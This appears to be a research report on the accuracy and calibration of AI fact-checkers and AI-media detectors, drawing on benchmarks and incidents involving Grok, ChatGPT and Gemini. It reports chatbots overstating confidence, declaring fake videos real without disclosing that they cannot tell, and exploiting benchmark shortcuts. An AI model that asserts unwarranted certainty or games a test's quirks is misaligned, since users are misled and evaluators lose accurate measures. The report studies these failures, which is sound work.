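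Grading only by the share of correct answers can rank the worse fact-checker first. If two models both know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, one that abstains on the other 300 scores 70%. One that guesses and gets 60 of them right scores 76%, but also makes 240 false statements. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses. Accounts on X face a similar incentive when there is no penalty for confident errors.

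The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not fully why they sound so sure. A test that checks only the final answer gives "probably B" the same point as "definitely B", so it doesn't reward one wording over the other. Kalai and colleagues also don't report an experiment in which changing the grading changed a model's behaviour. The last stage of Tulu 3's training is closer to such evidence, because its automatic checks worked much like a test that marks answers right or wrong, but it covers only one small model and one training recipe.

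### Separating inheritance from other causes

The evidence that post-training makes models overconfident is stronger than the evidence that imitation does, at least for the probabilities behind a model's answers. Imitation could explain more of the error in the percentages a model states, since much of that error was there before post-training. But a model could have picked up its flat, assertive tone from encyclopedias and news reports as easily as from exposés. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The same training can therefore remove a falsehood the model copied from the web and make the model more assertive.

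*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that GPT-5.6 Sol was heavily overconfident and Claude Fable 5 was not. Both presumably learned from much of the same public web, so the difference more likely comes from what each company did after training on that text, although companies also filter their web text differently.

The raters' dislike of hedges and the grading of tests both reward confident answers, as the market for attention does, but neither requires social media. The confidence heuristic and school exams that give no marks for a blank answer existed before social media.

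Researchers could separate the causes by training a model like OLMo, whose training data are public, from scratch on two versions of the same web text. In one version, software would rewrite exposés and other confident posts in hedged language without changing their claims. Researchers would then post-train each base model in four ways, combining either ordinary raters' preferences or preferences corrected for the bias against hedging with tests that either ignore or penalise wrong answers, for a total of eight models.

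If imitation matters, the models trained on hedged posts should state lower confidence before post-training, and some of that difference should remain afterwards. If the raters are responsible, the gap between confidence and accuracy should be widest in the four models trained on ordinary preferences. Test grading should mainly change how often a model abstains. The causes may reinforce each other, since raters can reward only wording that the model already produces.

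The researchers would have to test all eight models on both disputed pictures and trivia. If hedging the posts reduced overconfidence only about pictures, that would suggest models learn from exposés to overclaim about authenticity specifically. If it reduced overconfidence equally on both, that would suggest they learn a general style. To test whether any effect of the raters comes from the online environment, one could compare the preferences of heavy and light social media users, but people who already like confident answers may spend more time on social media.

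## How accurate AI fact-checkers are, and in which direction they err

On well-known factual claims, a recent model with web search makes very few mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history and common misconceptions, 57 of them true and 38 false. The model judged 93 correctly with web search and 92 without it, so it could apparently answer most of them from memory.

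The claims that people want checked are harder to check. In July 2026, the fact-checking platform Lenz gave 1,000 claims from its users to five models with web search: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. Each model had to label every claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. Nobody had established the right answers, so the study, *Beyond Benchmarks*, measures agreement between the models, not accuracy. All five models gave a usable verdict on 997 of the claims.

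| Largest gap between any two of the five verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
| True and False | 34 | 3% |

If each claim has one correct label, the disagreements between models give a minimum error rate. Even if the most common verdict was always right, one model was wrong on each of the 246 claims with a single dissenter, two on each of the 274 claims with two dissenters, and at least three on each of the 112 claims without a majority. That makes at least 1,130 wrong answers out of 4,985, or 23%. Many of these would be minor, since calling a claim True when it is only Mostly True rarely misleads anyone badly. The 34 claims that one model called True and another called False are more serious, because at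 least one of the two models was completely wrong.

(About 14% of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5 came from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which stepped in when Fable 5 returned no valid answer.)

Tests that use false claims from the news give mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims in January and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports more favourable results from an August test, in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, so they don't show that chatbots improved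 between January and August.

Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that chatbots will use it. In the same month, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fakes and false claims circulating at the time, both before and after it published its fact-checks of them.

Some chatbot errors overclaim without being outright false. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central misinformation about the more sensitive civic topics. But some chatbots gave outdated facts as current, or stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A rule stated that way can be right for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland, and nothing in the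 wording suggests that it varies.

### Grok and Perplexity compared with fact-checkers

Many people get AI fact-checks from a bot that replies in public on X. In the six months after X integrated Grok, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message Grok received, according to Indicator. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025.

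One paper compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. In the version released in February 2026, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either bot agreed with them.

Grok's 54.5% measures its agreement with the fact-checkers, not its accuracy, and some of the disagreements must have been the fact-checkers' mistakes. Suppose the fact-checkers are all equally accurate, err independently and never make the same mistake. Two of them then agree only when both are right, so 64% agreement means that each is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). A bot that was always right would agree with them only 80% of the time, so dividing the bots' scores by 0.8 gives an accuracy of about 68% for Grok and 72% for Perplexity.

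These estimates change under different assumptions. If the only options were true and false, two fact-checkers who were both wrong would also agree. Each fact-checker would then be right about 76% of the time, Grok 59% and Perplexity 65%. The calculation also fails if errors aren't independent. A bot that repeats a mistaken fact-check it found online will agree with fact-checkers more often without being more accurate. When human experts agree on fewer than two-thirds of posts, comparing a bot with them can show that it is worse than a typical fact-checker, but not precisely how often it is wrong.

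The two bots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false, and on the remaining third they differed more mildly. Excluding these milder differences, the bots agreed at most 79% of the time, close to the 80% to 84% that Wack and Warren found when they had a Perplexity model recheck Grok's clear verdicts.

Versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface (API) agreed with the human fact-checkers more often, and their scores did not differ significantly from the humans' agreement with each other. With only 100 posts, this doesn't prove that they were as good as the humans, but the higher agreement suggests that tests run through an API, as most are, can overstate the quality of the answers ordinary users receive.

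### What web search and supplied fact-checks add

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, on claims that PolitiFact had checked. Each model had to reproduce PolitiFact's exact rating on its six-point scale, from True to Pants on Fire, or answer that it didn't have enough information. In some conditions, the models also received summaries of PolitiFact articles, which a program had picked for their similarity to the claim. The table gives the share of 6,137 claims on which each of three models matched PolitiFact's rating.

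| Model | Claim only | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |

Unaided, GPT-4o scored lower than the 31% a program would have scored by answering "False" every time. The six-point scale explains part of this. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the much older GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false. An answer of "not enough information" could also never match a rating, so models lost points whenever they gave it.

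Models trained to reason at length did little better. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate of the models given only the claim, at 42%.

The summaries produced large gains, but each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries the program supplied included the right article 98% of the time, so the models mainly had to find the matching claim and copy its rating. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information, not by their reasoning. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that most of these models can use an answer they are given. To test the models' reasoning, the researchers could have removed the verdicts from the summaries and left the evidence.

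Web search had a similar advantage. Even without summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers. Gemini almost never cited a page, which may be why search didn't help it. Neither condition shows how a model would handle a claim that no professional has checked yet, and DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test breaking news.

When GPT-4o had both search and summaries, most of its remaining errors had little to do with whether a claim was true. In about 60% of them, PolitiFact had rated the claim Pants on Fire and GPT-4o had given it another rating, usually False. False and Pants on Fire, PolitiFact's two lowest ratings, both mean that a claim is inaccurate, but Pants on Fire also means that it is ridiculous.

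Newer models can do well with evidence that doesn't include a verdict. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that combines several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to check scientific claims against supplied evidence. It scored 96.2 out of 100 on the development data for a shared research task. Part of that score came from exploiting how the task paired its claims, which isn't possible when a user asks a chatbot a question.

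### Stated confidence on factual claims

The five models in *Beyond Benchmarks* also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The average rating was 9.0, and 76% of their answers came with a 9 or a 10. If a 9 means 90% confidence, the models were overconfident about the exact label by at least about 13 percentage points, because at most 77% of their answers can have been right. However, the prompt didn't define the scale as a probability, and a high rating may have reflected confidence that a claim was broadly true, even when the choice between two neighbouring labels was uncertain.

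The models' confidence did track how much they agreed. Verdicts differed by two or more steps on only 3% of the 451 claims where every model gave a confidence of at least 9, compared with 54% of the 149 claims where at least one model gave a 6 or lower. Someone who asks a single chatbot sees only one of the five scores, and the models use the scale differently. Claude Fable 5 averaged 8.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 9.5 on the same claims.

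On Yang's easier claims, GPT-5.4 with web search got 93 of 95 verdicts right, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a calibration error of about 1 point. Its Brier score was 0.021, the same score a model would get by giving those 95 verdicts with 98% confidence each. These results show that GPT-5.4 was right to be confident about easy claims in general, but not that it could tell which of its verdicts were wrong.

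Yang also built a version that could answer "uncertain". It declined to judge six claims, three true and three false, and got two of the other 89 wrong. The version that had to judge every claim also made two mistakes, so declining did not reduce errors, although with so few errors to avoid, the test could hardly have shown a reduction.

A model's confidence is least useful on the hardest questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) put medical questions to five recent open models, without search, and asked how confident they were. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On specialist questions, four of the five models scored between 0.41 and 0.54. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest score, which means it tended to be slightly more confident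 when it was wrong. The questions came from exams, not the news, but disputed claims can be just as difficult.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration on claims directly, again without search. The models' stated confidence was systematically too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was 23.5 points on scientific claims, and GPT-4o mini's was 39.4 points on claims that require combining several facts.

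Wang and colleagues got better estimates from two other signals. The first was how strongly the model's internal probabilities favoured one verdict over the other. The second was whether the model's explanations contradicted each other when it explained the claim twice, first assuming that it was true and then that it was false. For example, a model that knows the capital of Australia will mention Canberra both times. Combining the signals cut the two errors to 12.9 and 20.8 points. The models evidently held information about their own reliability that was missing from their stated percentages.

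### A paradox about confidence

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, now old, on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, without web search. Small models were more confident than large ones but less accurate, which the paper calls a confidence paradox. Meta's Llama 2 7B gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of its verdicts were right. When GPT-4o gave a definite verdict, it was right up to 89% of the time, but in some conditions it gave one on fewer than 40% of claims.

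Qazi and colleagues define confidence as the share of claims on which a model gives a definite verdict, and they counted any answer containing "probably" as no verdict. A model that said "probably false" about 1,000 claims and was right about 800 of them would be close to ideal as a fact-checker, yet it would count as having no confidence. Answering 40% of claims with 89% accuracy also doesn't make a model underconfident, although the paper's comparison with human psychology implies that it does. The model may have known which claims it could judge.

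The finding that small models should abstain more often is better supported. Based on the figures above, Llama would give a wrong verdict on about 35% of all claims and GPT-4o on about 4%. Qazi and colleagues point out that organisations with little money are the most likely to rely on small models. Most of the models were also less accurate on claims from poorer countries.

Caution can also make a fact-checker less useful. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. A refusal doesn't help a user with an urgent question, whereas an answer such as "probably false, but I found only one source" would help a little.

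### Whether models lean towards "false"

NewsGuard and NPR built their tests around false claims, so a chatbot that called everything false would have scored perfectly. Measuring which way a model errs requires testing it on true claims as well and calculating a separate error rate for each kind.

Early studies of ChatGPT differ on whether it errs more on true claims or false ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that ChatGPT identified 90% of false political headlines but labelled some true ones false. Saju and colleagues cite a study of 12,784 statements in which ChatGPT was more accurate on true claims than on false ones.

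The clearest lean towards "false" comes from a small model. In the PolitiFact test by DeVerna and colleagues, the smallest Llama model, working without summaries, rated roughly 70% of all claims Mostly False and almost none True. PolitiFact had rated only 15% of the claims Mostly False. A model this weak may have defaulted to one label because it couldn't judge the claims, so its lean is little evidence of how stronger systems err.

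Wang and colleagues write that false claims are typically the hardest to verify, but their results vary by dataset. With their method, GPT-4o scored higher on true claims than on false ones for science (0.72 against 0.62) and general knowledge (0.79 against 0.68). For claims that combined several facts, it scored much lower on true ones (0.52 against 0.76). These differences may not reflect a bias toward either verdict. They are differences in F1 scores, which combine the share of one kind of claim that a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one, and which tend to be higher for the more common kind. For example, a checker that correctly judges 80% of true claims and 80% of false claims favors neither verdict, but if three-quarters of the claims are true, its F1 score is 0.86 on true claims and 0.67 on false ones.

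The recheck by Wack and Warren gives a rough estimate for Grok. If Perplexity's verdicts are treated as correct, Grok rated about 21% of true posts false and 15% of false posts true. That is a modest lean towards false alarms, but it is based on 600 requests, and the same pattern would appear if Perplexity too often rated false posts true.

*Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't include correct answers for its claims, but it does show whether any of the five models rates claims false more often than the others. The models rated between 23% and 28% of the claims False or Mostly False, a narrow range. All five could still share a lean that comparing them wouldn't reveal. On the present evidence, AI fact-checkers don't err towards "false" as a general rule. The direction depends on the model and on the claims it checks.

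### One checker, two pools of claims

The reliability of a "false" verdict depends on how common false claims are, so a checker with fixed error rates can be well calibrated on one set of claims and overconfident on another. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 15% of true ones. Its developer tests it on an archive of professional fact-checks, where 89% of claims are false (counting everything not rated True or Mostly True), and finds that its "false" verdicts are right about 98% of the time. If people then use it on posts like those X users ask Grok about, 48.6% of which are false by Grok's own clear verdicts, its "false" verdicts would be right only about 85% of the time.

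| Per 1,000 claims | Archive, 89% false | Posts in use, 48.6% false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it calls false | 801 | 437 |
| True claims it calls false | 17 | 77 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are right | 98% | 85% |
| Share of "true" verdicts that are right | 51% | 90% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 89% | 87% |

The checker's overall accuracy hardly changes, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would notice nothing. But if the checker learned from the archive to state 98% confidence whenever it says "false", it is overconfident by 13 points in use. Users read that each true post it wrongly flags is almost certainly false.

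The checker's underconfidence in its "true" verdicts would be a larger error than its overconfidence in its "false" ones. It would learn from the archive that its "true" verdicts are right only 51% of the time, but in use they are right 90% of the time. It would therefore confirm accurate posts so hesitantly that the confirmation would be almost worthless. The Brier score penalty is about 0.15 per "true" verdict for the underconfidence and about 0.017 per "false" verdict for the overconfidence.

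The same problem affects a checker that weighs evidence for each claim separately. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is false are the starting odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is false than if it is true. The starting odds are 89 to 11, or about 8.1, in the archive and 48.6 to 51.4, or about 0.95, in use. A checker that starts from the archive's odds therefore overstates the odds of falsehood by a factor of about 8.6. If a post has a 50% chance of being false, the checker will put it at 90%.

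The checker would then inherit fact-checkers' choice of what to check. Their archives are a tempting source of training and test data because the claims already have verdicts. After removing claims with intermediate ratings, Qazi and colleagues had 125,215 false claims and 12,178 true ones, so 91% were false. They selected a more balanced test set, with 59% false, but a developer who used the whole archive would get nearly the imbalance in the example.

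Current models don't seem to always start by assuming that nine in ten claims are false. The five in *Beyond Benchmarks* rated between 60% and 73% of users' claims True or Mostly True. However, Lenz had rewritten the claims to remove emotional language, which may have made them look less like something from a fact-checker's archive than the original posts did.

Web search may also hide the problem, because strong evidence can outweigh the wrong starting odds. If the evidence favours "true" by 100 to 1, a checker puts the chance of falsehood at about 7% if it starts from the archive's odds and about 1% if it starts from the odds in use, so it calls the claim true either way. The starting odds matter most when a search finds almost nothing, as often happens in the first hours after someone posts a new video.

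## AI verdicts on photos and videos

Someone who asks a chatbot "is this real?" about a picture may want to know whether an AI generated it, whether someone edited it, whether the caption is right, or where it first appeared. The answers can differ. A photograph of a 2020 fire may be neither AI-generated nor edited, but a post presenting it as last night's missile strike is still false.

| Question | Evidence a chatbot can use | How the evidence can mislead |
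|---|---|---|
| Did an AI generate it? | Visual flaws, watermarks, the creator's original post | Compression can look like a flaw, and watermarks are easy to remove |
| Did someone edit it? | An earlier copy to compare it with | A harmless filter can leave the same traces as a serious edit |
| Is the caption right? | Landmarks, signs, other footage of the event, replies to the post | News reports can confirm the event but not the footage |
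| Where did it first appear? | Reverse image search, dates on web pages | The oldest copy a search finds may not be the first |

A chatbot often has only part of this evidence. It may receive a few still frames of a video, or a link to a post instead of the picture itself.

### Most pictures with notes are miscaptioned

For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a dataset called CONVEX from Community Notes that call a post misleading and mention an image or video. The notes date from January 2021 to January 2026.

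| | Images (66,135 entries) | Videos (86,131 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| Other | 0.2% | 2.3% |

A perfect detector of AI generation would therefore label about 84% of these images and 87% of these videos "not AI-generated", even though contributors had called all of the posts misleading. A user who took that label to mean "true" would usually be wrong.

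The categories rest on the crowd's judgments. CONVEX includes notes that X never displayed, and a note that wrongly calls a genuine video AI-generated counts towards the AI share. Keyword rules and Google's Gemma 3 model sorted the notes, and Gemma handled 73.7% of them alone, according to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*. When the researchers checked 600 entries by hand, they agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category. This check supports the sorting but doesn't show that the notes were right.

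Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, found a much lower share. About 5% of the 91,452 posts with helpful notes from January 2023 to January 2025 contained AI-generated content. Their count included posts without pictures and ended before the recent growth in AI video. The figure is also uncertain, because three research assistants who reviewed a sample judged 22% of the posts labelled "not AI" to be AI-generated. If taken at face value, their judgments would raise the overall share to about a quarter, but the assistants often disagreed.

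The share of AI-generated images also rises with popularity. They were on average 1.56 times as common among the most viral 1% of images in CONVEX as in the whole dataset, which implies that they made up roughly a quarter of that top 1%. A chatbot's starting estimate should therefore depend on how far a picture has spread as well as when someone posted it.

### Tests on AI-generated video and images

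NewsGuard's analysts made 20 videos of false news claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026). They removed the visible watermark with a free tool, then asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests. A typical answer was "The video does not appear to be AI-generated."

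NewsGuard counted refusals as failures and included no genuine videos. A larger test, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), measured both how often fakes were judged real and how often genuine videos were judged fake. It used 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other public events, and 16,056 fakes that nine video generators made from the clips' first frames. This imitates someone who turns a real news photograph into a false video.

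In June and July 2026, they showed 16 frames from each clip to several models, which had no access to the web or to information about the file. Twenty people also judged the videos. The last two columns of the table below show how much a verdict should change a viewer's mind, by Bayes' rule, if 12.8% of videos are fake, as in CONVEX.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Genuine clips called fake | Chance of a fake after a "fake" verdict | Chance of a fake after a "real" verdict |
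|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 28% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 1% | 45% | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 60% | 23% | 28% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 raised few false alarms because it labeled almost everything real. Its "real" verdict therefore provides almost no evidence, lowering the chance that a video is fake only from 12.8% to 12.4%. Gemini labeled videos fake more readily. Its "fake" verdict doubles the odds that a video is fake, but the video is still probably genuine.

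GPT-5.5 makes the opposite errors from viral exposés. It flagged only 1% of the genuine clips, far fewer than we should expect if it had learned from social media to suspect every war video. The result may be specific to this task, though, since the later GPT-5.6 Sol was well calibrated on AI-generated portraits.

GPT-5.5 also seems to have detected more than its verdicts showed. When asked to rate how AI-generated each clip looked, it rated fakes above genuine clips about 62% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but it still called nearly all of them real.

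Dedicated detectors did no better. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors at a threshold that would flag 5% of genuine clips. On average, they caught between 3% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about what flagging 5% of clips at random would catch.

Still images are somewhat easier. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three detectors and three general-purpose models on 10,866 images that CONVEX labels AI-generated and the same number of miscaptioned ones. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate, at 70%. It caught 55% of the AI-generated images and flagged 15% of the miscaptioned ones. In this balanced test, 79% of its "AI" verdicts were right. If 16.3% of the images were AI-generated, as in CONVEX as a whole, about 42% of those verdicts would be right.

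All six systems caught fewer fakes as image generators improved. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share caught by a detector called RINE fell from 75% to 39%, and Gemma's fell from 82% to 62%. False alarms hardly changed. Some of the apparent decline could come from errors in the labels, which rely on contributors' notes. Contributors often cite Grok's replies as evidence that a picture is fake, and if wrong notes became more common, more of the models' correct answers would be counted as missed fakes.

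### Why visual explanations are weak evidence

A chatbot that calls a video fake can usually list reasons, such as waxy skin or inconsistent shadows. Such a flaw is evidence of AI generation only if it is more common in generated videos than in genuine ones. The chatbot may also have reached its verdict for other reasons.

Liang and colleagues asked models to score five kinds of cue separately, including texture, lighting and motion. Gemini gave all five the same score in 55% of its complete answers, which suggests it often made one overall judgment and repeated it. GPT-5.5 usually gave different scores, but its motion scores were no better than chance at separating fake clips from real ones.

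Changing the answer format can reverse a model's verdict. When asked only for a verdict, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, labeled 80% of the fake clips and 74% of the genuine clips as fake. When it had to score the five cues first, it labeled fewer than 1% of the clips in each group as fake, from the same frames.

A model can also be right for a reason unrelated to the picture. Skyra, a model trained to detect AI-generated video, receives a timestamp with each frame and apparently learned to treat a length of five seconds as a sign of a fake. One version caught 34% of one generator's fakes when their lengths varied, but 96% when they all lasted about five seconds. In a dataset released for training such models, the final timestamp was exactly 5.00 seconds for 53% of the generated videos and 4% of the genuine ones. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers, Skyra's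 average accuracy fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, close to guessing.

Sharing a video destroys some of the evidence that detectors need. To simulate this, the researchers recompressed and shrank the clips, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge. The average share of fakes caught by Skyra and another specialised model, BusterX++, fell from 46% to 1.4%. On clips that had only been recompressed, adding the badge, which anyone can do, cut the share from 30% to 14%.

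### When an edit looks like a fake

One detection tool scored Netanyahu's coffee-shop video as "96.9 percent AI-generated", and people sharing the score claimed that the whole scene was invented. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* that someone seems to have applied a filter that slightly blurred the background, and that this edit apparently triggered the result.

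To test this weakness, Blachez and colleagues made two altered versions of each of their 15 authentic photographs. For the light edit, an AI tool improved the lighting and blurred the background. For the heavy edit, it changed the photograph's meaning, for example by adding smoke to a nuclear facility. The table shows how often four of the five detectors labeled each version AI-generated.

| Detector | Original | Light edit | Heavy edit |
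|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

The three detectors that caught most of the heavy edits also flagged most of the harmless ones. Sightengine, the fourth, avoided false alarms on the originals but missed two-thirds of the heavy edits. None of the four could reliably distinguish edits that changed what a photograph showed from edits that did not.

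This also makes the percentages hard to interpret. A score of 96.9% can be calibrated only if "AI-generated" has a defined meaning. If the term includes a blurred background, the score might be reasonable for Netanyahu's video, but it would be little evidence of whether he was alive.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools did better on genuine images than on fakes, and most missed AI edits to real photographs. ChatGPT failed to recognise an image it had generated moments earlier.

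### When chatbots look for sources

To check a photo's caption or date, a chatbot has to find sources as well as look at the picture. On June 9, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors during their deployment to Los Angeles. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had published them that day. Tuquero (2025) explains in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* that ChatGPT and Grok wrongly said the photographs came from the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. Some people called the photographs AI-generated. Miller (2025) found in *NO EVIDENCE Newsom Used AI Image Of National Guard Troops* that one such post's only evidence was red arrows pointing at unremarkable details.

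When a user told Grok about the *Chronicle*, it replied that it had checked and that the photographs were "likely from 2021, probably the U.S. Capitol", according to a *WIRED* article quoted in beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse*. Grok had changed the location but kept the wrong year. Both answers included hedges, but "likely" and "probably" don't indicate calibration if the model adds them to every guess. The Daily Dot reports that Grok told another user that the photographs were real and that the *Chronicle* had confirmed them.

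The false date seems to have started with a ChatGPT answer that an X user posted, according to Dirks in NewsGuard's Reality Check. If so, ChatGPT can't have copied the error from a viral exposé of these photographs. It may have confused them with similar pictures from 2021.

Grok's replies about a video that month show the influence of sources more clearly. After Iran's retaliatory strikes on Israel, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew over 6.8 million views on X. The post's author dared users to check it with Grok, and Grok replied 312 times. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* compares these replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of them said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, sometimes citing text that wasn't in the video. Grok sometimes gave contradictory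 answers within the same minute.

That inconsistency helps anyone looking for a particular answer. If each reply had an independent 31% chance of confirming the video, someone who asked three times would have a 67% chance of getting at least one confirmation to share.

The earliest screenshot showing the note dates from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing the note at 2:40. Grok used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although in some replies it still called the footage real. This is strong evidence that Grok's verdicts depend on what it finds, which can make them more or less accurate. Here they became more accurate because people had already checked the video.

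Reliable sources can also lead a chatbot to the wrong answer. When asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok said that the footage appeared real and cited CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. Their reports of strikes were accurate, and a real attack makes fake footage of it more plausible, but the reports were not about this video.

By 2026, chatbots were still making similar mistakes. Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It lists 33 major errors from the first round, 27 of them about pictures or videos. In 13 of these 27, at least one model accepted an AI-generated or otherwise fake picture as real. Ten errors involved giving genuine material the wrong place, date or event, and only one involved calling genuine footage AI-generated. The other three involved an edited photograph,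 a video game and a television series.

Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't tell from the list how often the models were wrong. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims on a retest. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to posts, not the image or video files. Some models may therefore have answered without access to the image or video.

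### What watermarks and signed metadata can prove

Provenance tools record where a file came from, so that nobody has to infer it from the pixels. One kind is signed metadata, and the main standard for it is C2PA. A camera or editing program computes a short code from the picture, and the code changes if anyone alters the picture. The camera or program then uses a secret key to sign the code and details such as the device and any edits. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

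A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the caption can still be wrong, and the photographer may have staged the scene. Many cameras don't sign their pictures, and a screenshot creates a new file without the original's signature.

Sora's watermark is a moving logo in the picture itself. When NewsGuard tested videos with the logo left in place, Gemini identified all of them as AI-generated, but ChatGPT failed to do so in 7.5% of tests and Grok in 30%. In one answer, Grok misidentified the logo as belonging to a broadcaster called "Sora News". In an earlier test for DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025), Grok cited part of a TikTok watermark on an AI-generated image as evidence that the image was authentic.

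Google's SynthID is an invisible watermark designed to survive cropping and similar changes. Gemini correctly identified all five images that NewsGuard made with Google's own generator, even after their visible marks were removed. But Google has announced such checks only for content made with its own AI, so finding no SynthID in a Sora video is not evidence that the video is real.

A missing mark is almost no evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose 16% of images are AI-generated, one in ten of those still carries a readable mark, and no genuine image does. Finding a mark would prove that an image is AI-generated, but finding none would lower the chance only from 16% to about 15%. Similarly, a photograph without signed metadata isn't suspicious as long as most genuine photographs have none.

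### Requiring an exact match

A system can require a particular kind of evidence before giving a verdict, instead of relying on its own confidence. The Community Writer's Screenshot Rejector, for example, requires an exactly matching source for any claim that a picture is out of context.

According to Miller and colleagues, the filter receives screenshots from several points in a video. If a note fails the first check, the system runs three more, and the note must pass all three.

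This second chance helps well-sourced notes much more than badly sourced ones. Suppose a well-sourced note has a 90% chance of passing any one check and a badly sourced note has a 20% chance. If the checks are independent, the extra round raises the well-sourced note's chance to 97% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9³) and the badly sourced note's only to 21% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2³).

The rule could have stopped the error about the National Guard photographs. A chatbot would have needed a page from 2021 showing the same pictures to date them to that year, and no such page could exist. It could still have mistaken a similar photograph for the same one or relied on a page with a false date.

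Developers could apply the same standard to verdicts of "real". Grok would then have needed a news report showing the same footage of collapsing buildings, not just a report that missiles had hit Tel Aviv. A video would have to match in more than one frame, because the fakes made by Liang and colleagues all begin with a frame from a genuine clip. A reverse search on that frame could lead to authentic news coverage, which would appear to confirm the rest of the video.

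## How verdicts change beliefs and errors get copied

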